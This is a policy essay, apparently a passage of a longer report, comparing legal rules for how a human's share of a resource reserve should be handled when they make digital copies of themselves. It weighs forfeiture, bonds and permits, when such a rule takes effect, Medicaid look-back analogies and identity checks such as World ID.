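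Hanson also explains that those wages might not last, because people who reason like the lawyer will keep making copies until pay falls to the lowest level they would accept. A few such people could bring down wages across a profession. Suppose one of Ana's copies earns 0.5 units a year, costs 0.1 to run and repays 0.3 on its loan, leaving 0.1. If its wage drops to 0.3, it is 0.1 short every year and has no share to fall back on.

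A copy that doesn't earn enough to cover its running costs may not last long. Shulman and Bostrom expect that "obsolete" minds will be erased under economic pressure so that their hardware can run newer minds that earn more. Many digital minds could then die young, despite being mature and capable of very long lives, unless somebody subsidised them. They suggest that such minds might have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives. Meeting that claim for Ana's nine copies would take less than a tenth of her share.

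Copies with jobs need the legal power to keep what they earn. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that digital people will have no legally protected rights by default, and argues there is a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue humans who wrong them. It also warns that some rights could help digital minds take over by giving them more legitimate power. Letting copies keep their wages adds little to that danger while wages stay close to running costs. Without that right, a keep rule would leave even a well-paid copy dependent on Ana.

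If a copy can't live on its wages, Ana is the obvious person to pay for its support. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that we would probably have extra obligations to human-like minds that owe their existence to us. Ana could owe this support without having done anything wrong. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Jeff Sebo gives the example of a parent who may have to pay for a window their child broke with a baseball, even though the parent isn't to blame. If the law added a duty of support to the keep rule, Ana would pay only for copies that could not support themselves.

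### Does a copy have a grievance?

Even a copy with enough to live on might object that Ana has a share and it does not. Sebo thinks it is obvious that if an original matters morally, each copy matters just as much, however many there are. He says twins are no less important for being twins. He also worries about how to stop people from making millions of copies before an election without disenfranchising the copies, who were created that way "through no fault of their own". Denying copies an income raises a similar worry about penalizing them for how they were created.

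A legislature could reply that the reserve has limited room. In another of Sebo's examples, 20 people are drowning and a lifeboat has room for five. The 15 left in the water still matter, although nobody can save them. The comparison is imperfect because a lifeboat's size is physically fixed, while a legislature decides how large the reserve is and who belongs to it. A copy that needs 0.1 units a year could fairly doubt that the reserve is too small to include it when someone else draws 10.

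The copy can also complain that it remembers going into the scanner with an income and waking up without one. The natural reply is that it also remembers agreeing to the scan. If the law was public, Ana knew that any copy would get nothing from the reserve, and she could have put money aside for it. This reply is good when a copy wakes up soon after a voluntary scan, but poor if a thief ran the scan or if somebody ran it 20 years later under a different law.

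Bostrom and Shulman warn against creating minds whose lives will probably be miserable, even if those minds approve of their own existence. So Ana's remembered consent might excuse giving a copy less than a full share, but it would not excuse leaving the copy without the means to keep running.

The same concern applies to copies that exist only to work for their original. Cold Takes' *Imagining yourself as a digital person* discusses temporary copies that help a permanent version of the same person and then retire, including the objection that this is unfair to the copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests the law could require that sentient digital minds be able to refuse tasks for good reasons and say when they want to leave their circumstances. But a copy can hardly refuse if Ana pays for its computer and may stop at any time, whereas guaranteed upkeep would make refusal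 a real option.

A copy therefore seems to have a good claim to its upkeep and wages, but a much weaker claim to a second full share. Letting the person who made the copy keep their whole share is defensible if the law separately protects the copy's upkeep and wages.

### One legal identity

Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, would reject the idea that the copy has lost anything, because she considers the copy and the original one person. She writes about "mindclones", software versions of people built from records of their memories, beliefs and mannerisms, not from brain scans. In *What Are Mindclones?*, she says the two share an identity even if they live apart for years and become very different. Some people may fear losing control of their lives to a mindclone, but she replies that few people refuse to marry for fear of a joint bank account, and that we will know our mindclones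 far better than we know our fiancées.

If the law adopted this view, Ana and her mindclone would have one share of 10 units, held like a joint account. Her neighbours would lose nothing. But neither holder would have a definite portion, so either could spend it all. With nine mindclones, ten holders could each try to withdraw the whole payment on the day it arrived, and Ana would probably not be the first to do so because she has to sleep.

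*What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010), a post on Rothblatt's blog, describes how a mindclone could get this status. The original would have to swear that the mindclone had shown the same personality, memories and values for at least a year, and psychologists might have to observe the pair for a year. The records and software behind the mindclone would have to meet government standards. The original would also have to accept that any reward or penalty for the mindclone applies to both of them. Until a digital mind passed these tests or gained an independent identity, its creator would have the duties of a parent, and neglecting or abandoning it would be a crime. The creator would therefore bear the cost both before the mind passed the tests, through parental support, and afterwards, through shared finances.

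Disturbingly, the original could then lawfully end a certified mindclone, provided the mindclone did not suffer, because it would be part of the original's identity. Ending an uncertified one would be murder. The post describes this as seemingly ironic and compares it with how differently society treats suicide and infanticide. A joint share would give Ana a motive to use this power, since an unemployed mindclone would spend money she could have spent herself. The post also says that a mindclone may do to its original whatever the original may do to it. Taken literally, that would let a mindclone end Ana, whose body costs 20 times as much to maintain as the mindclone does.

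Readers commenting on *What Are Mindclones?* objected that a person and their mindclone must be separate beings, since one can die while the other lives. One reader asked whether a person standing beside their mindclone would see through four eyes. The Escapist's review of Rothblatt's book *Virtually Human* reports that regular updates and synchronisation are supposed to keep the two minds as one. That might make a single identity more plausible, but Ana's copies have separate jobs and may not want to exchange memories every night.

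Ana and an emulation might still have duties to each other even if they share an identity. In his 2022 talk *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo imagines a "day-self" who wants to stay sober and a "night-self" who will want to drink. Many philosophers think that sufficiently connected minds no longer owe each other the duties that people owe to others. Sebo disagrees. He thinks the two selves should look for a compromise and use coercion only as a last resort. If he is right about two sides of one person, Ana can hardly justify taking the whole share from an emulation just because the law calls them one person.

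A mindclone might also want a separate legal identity. *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* (Rothblatt, 2012) discusses people revived in several versions after death. Rothblatt expects most versions to prefer a single legal identity, but would let any of them ask a court for a separate one, with psychologists testifying that it had become a different person. That version would then get something like a birth certificate. Rothblatt compares this to no-fault divorce, but doesn't say how the versions would divide their property.

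The main question for a reserve is how much a mindclone takes when it separates from its original. Rules modeled on divorce might give the departing mindclone half of Ana's share, while rules modeled on birth would give it nothing. If each separation brought a new full share, people could take over the pool by copying themselves and then separating. A legislature that liked Rothblatt's proposal could let mindclones leave with enough for their upkeep but no new claim on the reserve.

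### Forfeiture as a price

Under forfeiture, Ana loses 10 units a year when she makes her first copy and nothing more for any later one. Under an equal split, each copy reduces her share by less than the one before: 5 units a year for the first, 1.67 for the second and 0.83 for the third. In general, copy number *n* reduces it by 10/(*n*(*n* + 1)) units, or about 0.001 for the hundredth. Under either rule, she can never lose more than the 10 units she started with.

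Losing the whole share discourages the wrong people. It may stop someone from making one or two copies, but it gives anyone determined to copy a reason to make dozens. Suppose each of Ana's copies earns 0.4 units more than it needs and willingly sends her the surplus. If she makes one copy for company, forfeiture cuts her income from 10 units to 0.4. With 25 copies she breaks even, and with 26 she profits. An equal split has nearly the same effect, because she breaks even at 24 copies and profits from the 25th.

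Large copy families are the most likely to affect other people. Hanson predicts that a large fraction of contract lawyers could be copies of a single person. In a mailing-list exchange that Hanson (2000) quotes, one side suggests that people who copy themselves heavily may prefer many poorer copies to one richer self, much as parents prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure. Hal Finney objects that each decision to copy can also lower other people's wages. Forfeiture gives Ana no reason to consider that harm after her first copy.

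Replying to a critic of his 1994 article, Hanson repeats that politicians would do better to tax uploads and copies than to forbid them. He does not discuss a reserve, but a yearly tax on each copy could apply to the thousandth as well as the first, and the revenue could support copies who had lost their jobs.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that some groups of minds might be willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, so the threat of personal punishment would not deter them. The law might then have to aim its sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created it. If Ana made copies that did not care what happened to them, punishing her could be the only effective deterrent. This is a reason to punish her for harm that the copies do, rather than for making them, and most copies of ordinary people would care a good deal about their own futures. Losing 10 units a year might also fail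 to deter a creator devoted enough to make an army for a cause.

*What If the Mindware Is Buggy* proposes a more fitting penalty. It treats creating digital minds as part of our reproductive rights, and argues that people who fail in the duties that come with those rights should lose the ones they have abused. Someone who neglected their copies would lose the right to make more. This penalty responds to bad conduct and leaves the offender with money to care for their existing copies.

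### Who gains when someone forfeits

In a fixed pool, each forfeiture increases the shares of the remaining claimants. If half of the 100 claimants copy themselves and lose their shares, the other 50 get 20 units each. The increase gets larger as the number of claimants falls. With *N* claimants left, one more forfeiture raises each remaining share by 1,000/(*N*(*N* − 1)) units, which is 0.10 when *N* is 100, 0.41 when it is 50 and 11.1 when it is 10.

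This gives people a motive to accuse their neighbours of copying, or to tempt them into it. Suppose Ana is in debt, and the other 99 offer her a free scan and 15 units in cash. Each contributes 0.15 units (leaving aside the price of the scan), gets it back in 18 months and profits every year after that. Ana gives up 10 units a year for life. An accusation could cost less than a bribe, and the accusers would profit whether or not it was true.

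The motive disappears if the neighbours do not receive the money. Ana's 10 units could instead keep 100 copies running that cannot support themselves. Under a fixed guarantee, the neighbours would gain nothing either, but the government would have a motive of its own, because it would save 10 units a year for each person it found to have copied themselves.

Forfeiting the share would cost someone with 1,000 units a year from other sources only about 1% of their income, but it would ruin someone who lived on the share. Most copies would therefore be copies of rich people. Since copies begin with their original's opinions and habits, the digital population would overrepresent those of the rich.

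### Floors and allowances

A legislature could make forfeiture less cruel by leaving the original enough to live on, but that would not make it any better at limiting large copy families. If Ana needs 2 units a year and the law takes the other 8, she will not starve, and each neighbour gets 10.08. She still loses all 8 units when she makes her first copy and nothing more for later ones. If each copy sends her 0.4 units, she breaks even at 20 copies, instead of 25 under full forfeiture.

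A rule could also let people make a few copies freely and lose the share only if they make more. With an allowance of three, someone who wanted a copy for company would lose nothing. But people would lose 10 units a year for making a fourth copy and nothing more for making a fifth, so anyone who wanted more than three would again have a reason to make dozens.

The allowance would have to belong to the copy family as a whole. If every member had an allowance of three, Ana could make three copies, each of those could make three more, and each of those nine could make another three. The family would then have 40 members without anyone having exceeded the limit.

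A sliding scale avoids the sudden loss. The law might take 1 unit a year for each copy beyond the third and leave Ana at least 2. She would lose 6 units for making nine copies and one more for the tenth. But after 11 copies she would be down to 2 units, and she would lose nothing more for the twelfth. Every penalty taken from the share has this problem, because people can keep making copies after they have lost all that the law can take from it. To discourage someone who can make a thousand copies, the law needs a charge on their other wealth or a limit on the number of copies.

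### Bonds and permits

The bonds and permits that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for the garden-debris reactor could also work for copies. A bond works better for copies than for babies because a copy costs so little to keep. At 2% interest after inflation, 5 units would yield 0.1 units a year indefinitely, enough to run one copy at normal speed. If Ana lived on 2 units a year and saved the other 8, she could afford a new copy every seven or eight months. Nine copies would require 45 units, and 900 copies 4,500. A copy that ran ten times as fast would need a bond of about 50 units.

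A bond makes each copy cost as much as the one before, and the money supports the copy instead of enriching the neighbours. Ana also keeps her share. But if she got the 5 units back whenever a copy stopped running, she could make money by deleting it. Lawmakers could instead put the money into a fund for other copies. They would also need to review the amount from time to time, since lower interest rates or higher electricity prices could leave the bond too small.

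A bond can't guarantee that a copy is treated well. Bostrom and Shulman note that profit-oriented firms and states may create digital minds without the sympathies that parents normally have. They want the law to prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives. The state could attach conditions about treatment to a permit and refuse further permits to anyone who broke them.

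Permits could also limit the total number of copies. When copies have no claim on the pool, a limit would not affect the neighbours' payments, but it could slow the fall in wages and protect other public budgets. Suppose the state issued ten permits to each of the reserve's 100 members. If people could not sell their permits, no copy family could have more than ten copies. If they could, a rich person might buy all 1,000, but the sellers would be paid, whereas under forfeiture a poor person who copies loses the whole share. A limit on the size of each family would prevent the buyer from dominating a profession or an electorate.

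The most promising combination is to let people who copy themselves keep their whole share, require a bond for each new copy, and add permits if the number of copies threatens to harm other people. This protects both the woman with a body to feed and the minds she makes, and each copy after the first still costs her something.

### The rules compared

In the table, Ana has made nine copies in the 100-person reserve, and any money she forfeits goes to the other members. Amounts exclude wages and, unless marked otherwise, are in units per year. The last column shows the cost to Ana of making a tenth copy.

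| Rule | Ana gets | Each copy gets | Each non-copier gets | Cost to Ana of a tenth copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full share for every copy | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.17 | 0.08 |
| Keep rule | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Keep rule with a duty of support | 9.1 if no copy has work | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Keep rule with a bond | 10, after paying 45 once | 0.1 from the bond | 10 | 5, paid once |
| Keep rule with permits | 10, less the price of any permits she buys | 0 | 10 | The price of a permit, if one is available |
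| Joint share under one legal identity | No fixed portion of the family's 10 | No fixed portion | 10 | Whatever the copy spends |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Branch split, nine copies made at once | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Split by need | 6.9 | 0.34 | 10 | 0.23 |
| Forfeiture | 0 | 0 | 10.10 | 0 (the first cost 10) |
| Forfeiture down to a floor of 2 | 2 | 0 | 10.08 | 0 (the first cost 8) |
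| Forfeiture above three copies | 0 | 0 | 10.10 | 0 (the fourth cost 10) |
| Loss of 1 per copy above three, with a floor of 2 | 4 | 0 | 10.06 | 1 |

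## When the rule takes effect

A rule about copying needs a trigger date, because years can pass between the day Ana is scanned and the day a copy of her asks for money. The trigger could be the scan, the storage of the file, the first run of a copy, the point where the copy's life diverges from the original's, or the copy's first claim to resources. Even a law that lets Ana keep her share and charges her a bond for each copy needs a due date for the bond. Writers on emulation discuss some of these events as puzzles about identity or property, so using them as dates in a benefits law extends their work.

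### Five possible triggers

The scan is easy to date. Ana has to be present, the clinic keeps records, and its staff can explain the consequences before she agrees. But a scan produces only a recording, which she may never run, so reducing her share at this point would penalise people who wanted a medical record. The rule would also be easy to avoid. Ana could be scanned before the law took effect, or in a country without such a law, and run the file whenever she liked. The rule would also miss copies made from other copies, since these need no scan.

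In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the emulation researcher Anders Sandberg asks whether copies start out with equal shares of the original's property and, if so, what happens to inactive backup copies. If the rule took effect when a copy was stored, backups would count. This makes some sense because anyone who holds the file can start a mind in secret. But a stored file feels nothing and needs almost no resources, and duplicating it creates no more experience. In the blog post *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel imagines conscious AI neighbours who pay for a backup every year in case an accident destroys them. Humans might want the same insurance, and a storage trigger would penalise them for it. They could also evade the rule by encrypting the file and splitting it among ten countries, so that no country held a complete copy.

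Somebody new begins to have needs when a copy is first run. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, so a second run from the same file should count as well. Owners could hide a run or describe it as a test. If the law ignored runs shorter than an hour, Ana could run a copy for 59 minutes at a time, and at ten times human speed each session would feel like almost ten hours to the copy. Any exemption for tests should therefore measure time as the copy experiences it and add the sessions together.

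Divergence matters because a copy that lives its own life has the best reason to want its own income. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) observes that two successors of a man called Bob are in different places immediately after the replication, and that their thoughts and memories become distinct too. If any difference counts, a copy diverges when it is first run, so divergence adds nothing as a separate trigger. If the law requires a large difference, nobody can say when it has occurred, and copies could delay it by exchanging memories every night.

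The rule could take effect when a copy first applies for resources. This is the event that matters most to the neighbours, since a copy takes nothing from the pool until it applies, and the application leaves a dated record. However, an original could avoid the rule by putting a copy to work and never letting it apply. If the reserve excludes digital minds, copies might never apply, and the rule would then never take effect.

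The copy's first run therefore seems the best main trigger for the rule. The scan date is still useful as evidence of what the person agreed to, and the claim date can determine when any payments to the copy begin. The original should have to post a bond before the first run, because if they refused to pay afterwards, the state would have to support the copy.

### Yearly payments and single payouts

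If the reserve pays 10 units every January and Ana runs her first copy in February, a forfeiture rule can stop every later payment. She can keep at most one year's income by collecting it before she runs the copy. Monthly payments would reduce that maximum to 0.83 units.

A reserve could also pay everyone once. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a quadrillionth of the universe for each person, which sounds more like a grant of property than a yearly income. At 2% interest after inflation, a payout of 274 units would give a 40-year-old 10 units a year until age 80. If Ana collected it on Monday and copied herself on Tuesday, she would keep all of it under a law that could only stop future payments.

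A waiting period could require people to go five years without copying themselves before they collect their reserved share. But this would delay the money for everyone, including people who never intend to copy themselves, and a patient person could still wait, collect and then copy.

A repayment duty would reclaim the part of the payout meant for the years after copying. If Ana copied herself one year after collecting, forfeiture would require her to repay 269 units, the value of the remaining 39 payments. Under an equal split with one copy, she would owe the copy about half of that. Under either rule, the duty works only if she still has the money.

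Paying in stages limits how much the reserve can lose. If it paid four years' income at a time, Ana could keep at most 40 units by collecting a payment before copying herself. Shorter stages protect the reserve better but leave her with less to spend at once on something large, such as a house.

These precautions are unnecessary if Ana keeps her share and pays 5 units into a bond for each copy, because she owes the same whether she copies herself before or after collecting. She could still spend too much of the payout on bonds. If the law set aside enough to give her the 2 units a year she needs to live, about 219 units would remain, which would cover the bonds for 43 copies.

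### The Medicaid look-back period

American law already has a rule for people who might give away money to qualify for a benefit. Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, pays for long-term nursing-home care only if the patient has few assets, in most states no more than $2,000. To stop people from giving their savings to their children and applying the next day, officials check for gifts made before the application. They usually check the previous 60 months, according to ElderLawAnswers' *How Much Can You Give Away and Still Qualify for Medicaid?* (2026), although *Medicaid's Look-Back Period*, a consumer guide, lists California and New York as exceptions.

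The U.S. Code sets the length of the penalty by dividing the value of the gifts by the average monthly cost of private nursing care. If someone gave away $90,000 and care cost $9,000 a month, Medicaid would not pay for their care for ten months.

*A Penny Saved Can Be a Penalty Earned* (Reif, 2010) illustrates how Medicaid's look-back rule can penalise people for gifts but not for spending on themselves. In a fictional example, Agnes gives $45,000 to a niece for medical school and $45,000 to a nephew injured in a car accident. Four years later she unexpectedly needs a nursing home, and Medicaid won't pay because of the gifts. Her friend Florence, who had the same savings, buys a Mercedes and a new kitchen and qualifies within two months. A look-back rule for copying could be just as arbitrary, reclaiming money from a woman who made one copy for company but not from a man who spent his payout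 on a data centre.

The penalty's start date has also caused trouble. The penalty used to begin in the month of the gift, so it had often ended before the giver applied. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 540 application files from three states and found that about 10% of approved applicants had given away assets, but only two of them had to wait for coverage, according to McKnight's. Congress changed the rule for gifts made from 8 February 2006, and the penalty now starts only when the giver is in care and would otherwise qualify for coverage. ElderLawAnswers points out that the giver may have no money left to pay for care by then.

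A reserve that suspended a copier's payments would have the same difficulty. A five-year suspension from the day of copying would have no effect on someone who had just collected 40 years' income. If the suspension began when that money ran out, it could leave them destitute.

The U.S. Code requires states to waive the penalty in cases of undue hardship, but Reif considers the waivers useless because states apply them so restrictively. California's criteria are broad on paper and include the loss of food, clothing or shelter (California Department of Health Care Services, *Transfers of Assets for Long-Term Care Medi-Cal and Periods of Ineligibility*, 2025). For a reserve, a guaranteed minimum income would be safer than a waiver that depends on an official's judgement.

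Long windows are also hard to enforce. GAO's *Medicaid Long-Term Care* found in a 2011 survey that 31 states asked for less than 60 months of documents. GAO's *Medicaid* (2014) describes ways to reduce countable assets without giving them away, such as paying for a funeral in advance or converting savings into an annuity. People who wanted to copy themselves could get around a window even more simply by storing a scan for as long as necessary, whereas an old person can't put off a stroke until the window has passed.

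Suppose the reserve reclaimed payouts only from people who copied themselves within five years of collecting. Ana would owe about 250 units if she copied herself on the last day of those five years, but nothing if she waited one more day. If the debt instead fell gradually over the 40 years the payout was meant to cover, waiting one more day would save her almost nothing.

### Three people and five triggers

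In this example, a reserve adopts its rule on 1 January 2060 and that day pays 274 units to each of three 40-year-olds, to last until they are 80. Anyone who triggers the rule forfeits their share and must repay the part of the payout meant to cover the time after the trigger.

- **Omar** was scanned and ran a copy in March 2058. His clinic still has the file. The copy asks for a share on 1 January 2061.
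- **Lena** is scanned and runs a copy on 1 January 2061, a year after the payout. Her clinic loads the scan straight into a running emulation and keeps no separate file. The copy asks for a share on 1 January 2064.
- **Tomas** has a scan made and stored on 1 January 2062. He first runs it on 1 January 2095, when he is 75, and the copy asks for a share a year later.

The table shows how much each of them would have to repay.

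| Trigger | Omar | Lena | Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 0, because it came before the rule | 269 | 264, with no copy running until 2095 |
| Storage | 274, because the file still exists in 2060 | 0, because there is no stored file | 264 |
| First run | 0, because it came before the rule | 269 | 47 |
| Divergence, if any difference counts | 0 | 269 | 47 |
| Divergence, if only a large difference counts | No clear date | No clear date | 47, because he has lived 33 years since the scan |
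| First claim | 269 | 255 | 38 |

The storage trigger gives the strangest results. Lena loses nothing even though she has a conscious copy, while Tomas loses nearly everything for owning a file. Under the scan trigger, Tomas would lose the same amount even if he never ran the copy. Under a claim trigger, Omar loses resources because of something his copy did three years after his own decision.

The results for all three are more sensible if the rule takes effect when a copy is first run. Omar pays nothing for an act that no rule covered, and Tomas repays only the last five years of his payout. But under a five-year window Tomas would owe nothing, because he ran his copy 35 years after collecting. If a bond replaced forfeiture, Lena and Tomas would each pay 5 units, which seems fairer because their copies cost the same to run.

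### Copies made before the rule

Omar could not have considered a law that didn't exist yet, and penalising him now would not prevent a copy he already made in 2058. It would also give people less reason to trust that they won't be penalised later for lawful decisions.

California faced a similar question when it restored the asset limit in its Medicaid programme in January 2026, two years after removing it. Justice in Aging explains that assets did not affect eligibility during those two years, so what people did with them then "cannot be counted against them". In one of the state's examples, someone gives a grandchild $15,000 in December 2025, applies for nursing-home coverage in February 2026 and qualifies at once.

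The state is also phasing the window back in. Officials review 11 months of transfers for a person who applies in December 2026, and will not review the full 30 months until July 2028. Similarly, in 2006 Congress applied the 60-month window and the later penalty date only to new gifts.

Exempting Omar would take very little from his neighbours. If he belonged to the 100-person reserve and drew yearly payments, letting him keep his 10 units would mean that each of the others missed out on the extra 0.10 units they would gain if he forfeited them. The exemption would not entitle his copy to a share, and refusing the copy a share in 2060 would take away nothing it already had.

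The exemption should cover only Omar's first act of copying. If he runs another copy in 2070, or his first copy copies itself, the new copy falls under the rule. So does a new copy run from an old scan. Someone who stored a scan in 2055 and runs it in 2095 has had 35 years' notice. If the exemption depended on the date of the scan, that person would be exempt for life, and everybody else could get the same exemption by being scanned before the rule took effect.

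Even with a first-run trigger, people might hurry to make copies while the legislature debated the rule. Someone who made 900 copies before a bond rule began would avoid paying 4,500 units. The legislature could discourage this by applying the rule to every copy first run after the bill was published. That seems reasonable for a bond of 5 units per copy, but it is harder to defend for forfeiture, because a person could lose a lifetime's income under a bill that changed several times before it passed.

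Omar's copy still needs 0.1 units a year, so a duty to support it from 2060 onwards would meet a continuing need rather than penalize him for the past. But if Omar had made 900 copies, they would need 90 units a year, nine times his income. He would have made them before anyone told him to set money aside, so public money would have to cover most of their upkeep.

If the reserve is paid yearly, a smaller question is how to adjust payments when someone makes a copy after the rule begins. Texas Health and Human Services' *I-5000, Calculation of Penalty Period* instructs officials not to impose a penalty retroactively when someone already on Medicaid reports a gift. Before imposing a penalty, they must send a notice and explain the hardship exception. Similarly, the rule could reduce only later payments for people who report a copy, and require repayment from those who hide one.

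### If the copies end or merge

Medicaid lifts its penalty for giving away assets if the applicant gets all of them back. The recipient loses only the gift, whereas undoing the making of a copy would require somebody to end the copy.

If Ana lost her 10 units a year for making one copy, and got them back once it was deleted, she could regain her livelihood by deleting it. Schwitzgebel considers an AI system that has a 15% chance of being a person and costs $10 a month to run. He argues that deleting it to save the money might be morally similar to exposing a human being to a 15% risk of death to save the same amount. A faithful emulation of Ana would probably have a much better claim to be a person, and she would gain far more by deleting it. Splitting the share equally between Ana and her only copy would also give her a reason to delete it, though a weaker one, since her income would rise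 from 5 units to 10.

But never restoring the share could be very harsh. Suppose Ana runs a copy at 25 and a fire destroys it a week later. If she lived to 80, she would lose 10 units a year for the next 55 years. Bostrom and Shulman advise society as a whole against making too many specific permanent choices early, and the advice also suits a young person trying a new technology.

The law could restore the share if a copy was lost in an accident or freely chose to stop, but not if the original deleted the copy. However, people can stage accidents, and a copy whose computer belongs to Ana may agree to stop because she wants it to. An independent inquiry would help, as would restoring the share slowly, perhaps by 1 unit a year over ten years, so that ending a copy brought little immediate gain.

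Backups might make an ending less final, and Schwitzgebel expects "death" to become a matter of degree for beings that have them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the full state of an advanced AI system when an instance of it ends, and suggest that it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of the running budget on storage. For one of Ana's copies, that would be 0.0001 units a year. A legislature could require an independent archive to hold the file before Ana's share is restored. Ana would then lose income if anyone restarted the copy, so she should not decide whether to restart it. An old backup would also be a poor substitute, because a copy restored in December from a January file would have lost most of a year.

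Merging raises the same problem, even though no copy is obviously deleted. Under an equal split with nine copies, Ana's portion would rise from 1 unit to 5 if the nine merged into one, so she would have reason to press them to merge even if some wanted to stay separate. A reserve could wait to recognise a merger until an official had interviewed each copy alone.

If surgeons could one day merge the copy's memories into Ana's brain, and both she and the copy wanted it, the case for restoring her share would be stronger. One person would then remember both lives, and there would be no separate copy to support.

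If the law never took Ana's share, lawmakers would not have to decide when to give it back. She would gain nothing by ending or merging the copies she had made, as long as her bonds stayed in the fund for other copies.

### When the original dies

A share reserved for a biological human would normally end when that human dies. Ana's copies might object that she hasn't died, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person can survive as an emulation, much as someone survives a coma. However, the reserve excluded the copies while Ana was alive because they did not have human bodies, and that is still true after her death.

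If copies could inherit a place in the reserve, that place might never become free again, because software need not grow old. Suppose each of the 100 members left one copy that took over their claim, and 100 newly born humans joined with claims of their own. The pool would then have 200 claimants, who would get 5 units each. After nine such generations there would be 1,000 claimants, and each living human would get 1 unit, half of what a body needs.

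Inheritance would also give copies a reason to want the original dead. Under a keep rule, they might go from nothing to a full share when the original died. If the family's claim ended with Ana's death, copies that lived on part of her share would have a strong reason to look after her. But they would lose that income on the day she died, and those without work might stop running soon afterwards. A bond prevents this because its interest keeps paying for a copy after the original dies. Without a bond, the law could continue to fund the copies' upkeep but end the rest of the share.

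A single payout raises a different problem, because the person may die before using all of it. If Ana collected 274 units at 40 and died at 50, the part meant for the next 30 years would be worth about 224. If other people may leave such money to a nephew, it is hard to see why she should not leave it to her copies. A reserve might instead reclaim the unused part from everyone's estate. Medicaid recovers some of its costs this way, but the U.S. Code makes states wait while the patient has a surviving spouse, a child under 21, or a child who is blind or disabled. A reserve could do the same while any copy depended on the money.

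Bostrom and Shulman also find it very plausible that past generations should receive some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation, because one can arguably benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes or building more or less accurate replicas of them. In the 100-person reserve, 1% would be 10 units a year, enough to run 100 copies. A fund of that size could support copies whose originals had died, without giving any of those copies a permanent place among the living claimants.

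Finally, a scan may outlast the person who made it. If Tomas died in 2090 and his daughter ran the file in 2095, he would have no share left for the law to reduce. His daughter would have created the new mind, so she should pay the bond.

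## Checking who has copied and settling disputes

An administrator may have to establish that the person claiming a share is one living human, that a particular digital mind derives from that person, and that the person chose to make it. Which of these checks are needed depends on the rule. If Ana keeps her share and her copies get nothing, the administrator can pay her after checking only that she is alive and has not enrolled twice. Charging her a bond, splitting her share or taking it away also requires evidence about her copies. Some identity systems already check that a person is a unique human, but none of them can trace an emulation to its original.

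### Proving that a claimant is one living human

This check is usually called proof of personhood. *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) defines it as showing that a real person controls an account and controls no other, ideally without revealing who that person is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) discusses the value of such tools for telling who is real online.

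The best-known system is World ID, from a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. A sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human before they get an ID (Torpey, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, 2026). World also accepts weaker evidence, either a selfie or a government document, and each company that uses World ID chooses which level to require (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). Only the Orb check shows that someone is a unique person, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). A reserve would need the Orb check, because a selfie doesn't show whether Ana has already enrolled under another name.

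Irises are very good evidence of uniqueness. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005) compared 632,500 images from a border-crossing programme with one another and found a false match rate below 1 in 200 billion. A worldwide register could still make mistakes. If the rate were exactly 1 in 200 billion, the last of eight billion people to enrol would have about a 4% chance of matching a stranger, because the system would compare their iris with eight billion others. Checking both eyes should make this much rarer, but people the system wrongly turned away would still need a right of appeal.

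An emulation has no irises, so it can't enrol at an Orb, but it might be able to use Ana's enrolment. It remembers every password she knew on the day of the scan, and it could probably generate convincing video of her face. After her death, it could go on collecting her share. World's check for video calls compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and with frames from the call. Torpey reports that one check lasts 24 hours by default and that employers can extend this to 30 days. A reserve that pays people for decades should also require an occasional visit in person. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that in April 2026 World replaced IDs that worked on only one device with accounts that users can recover. A reserve's account recovery must not depend on anything Ana knows, because her copies know it too.

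### AI agents that act under a verified human

People can already lend their proof of personhood to software. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) describes AgentKit, a toolkit that World launched in March 2026. Someone who has passed an Orb check can register one or more AI agents under their World ID. Each agent can then give compatible websites cryptographic proof that a unique human is behind it, without revealing who. Individuals can now link common agents such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. In The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce*, the product chief of World's parent company compares the arrangement to a power of attorney.

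This helps count claimants. World argues that per-person limits are useful because agents can multiply while the human population stays finite. The proof provides what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, which is all a reserve needs for ordinary AI assistants.

According to documentation from Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, AgentKit's registry links the addresses of digital wallets to verified humans. But the registry doesn't show what kind of program is using a wallet. If Ana gave her wallet to an emulation of herself, a website would see the same proof as it would from a program that books restaurants. She could also register the emulation under a friend's ID, or not register it at all. World ID's single-use codes, which protect privacy by stopping websites from tracking a person, would probably also stop an official from counting Ana's agents.

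Other ways of identifying agents have similar gaps. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that an agent's uniqueness must rest on its model, operator and declared capabilities, not on biological identity. Ana's nine copies would share all three at first, so they would count as one agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes registries that name each agent's owner and credentials that bind the agent to that owner. But the owner may not be the person who was copied. If a hospital ran a copy of its best surgeon, the registry might name the hospital.

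### Linking a copy to its original

The simplest way to trace copies would be to record them from the start. A clinic could give each scan a serial number, and the law could forbid anyone to run the file without logging that number and the consent of the person scanned. Copies of copies would inherit the number. For honest people, the log would show when the scan was first run and how much they owed in bonds.

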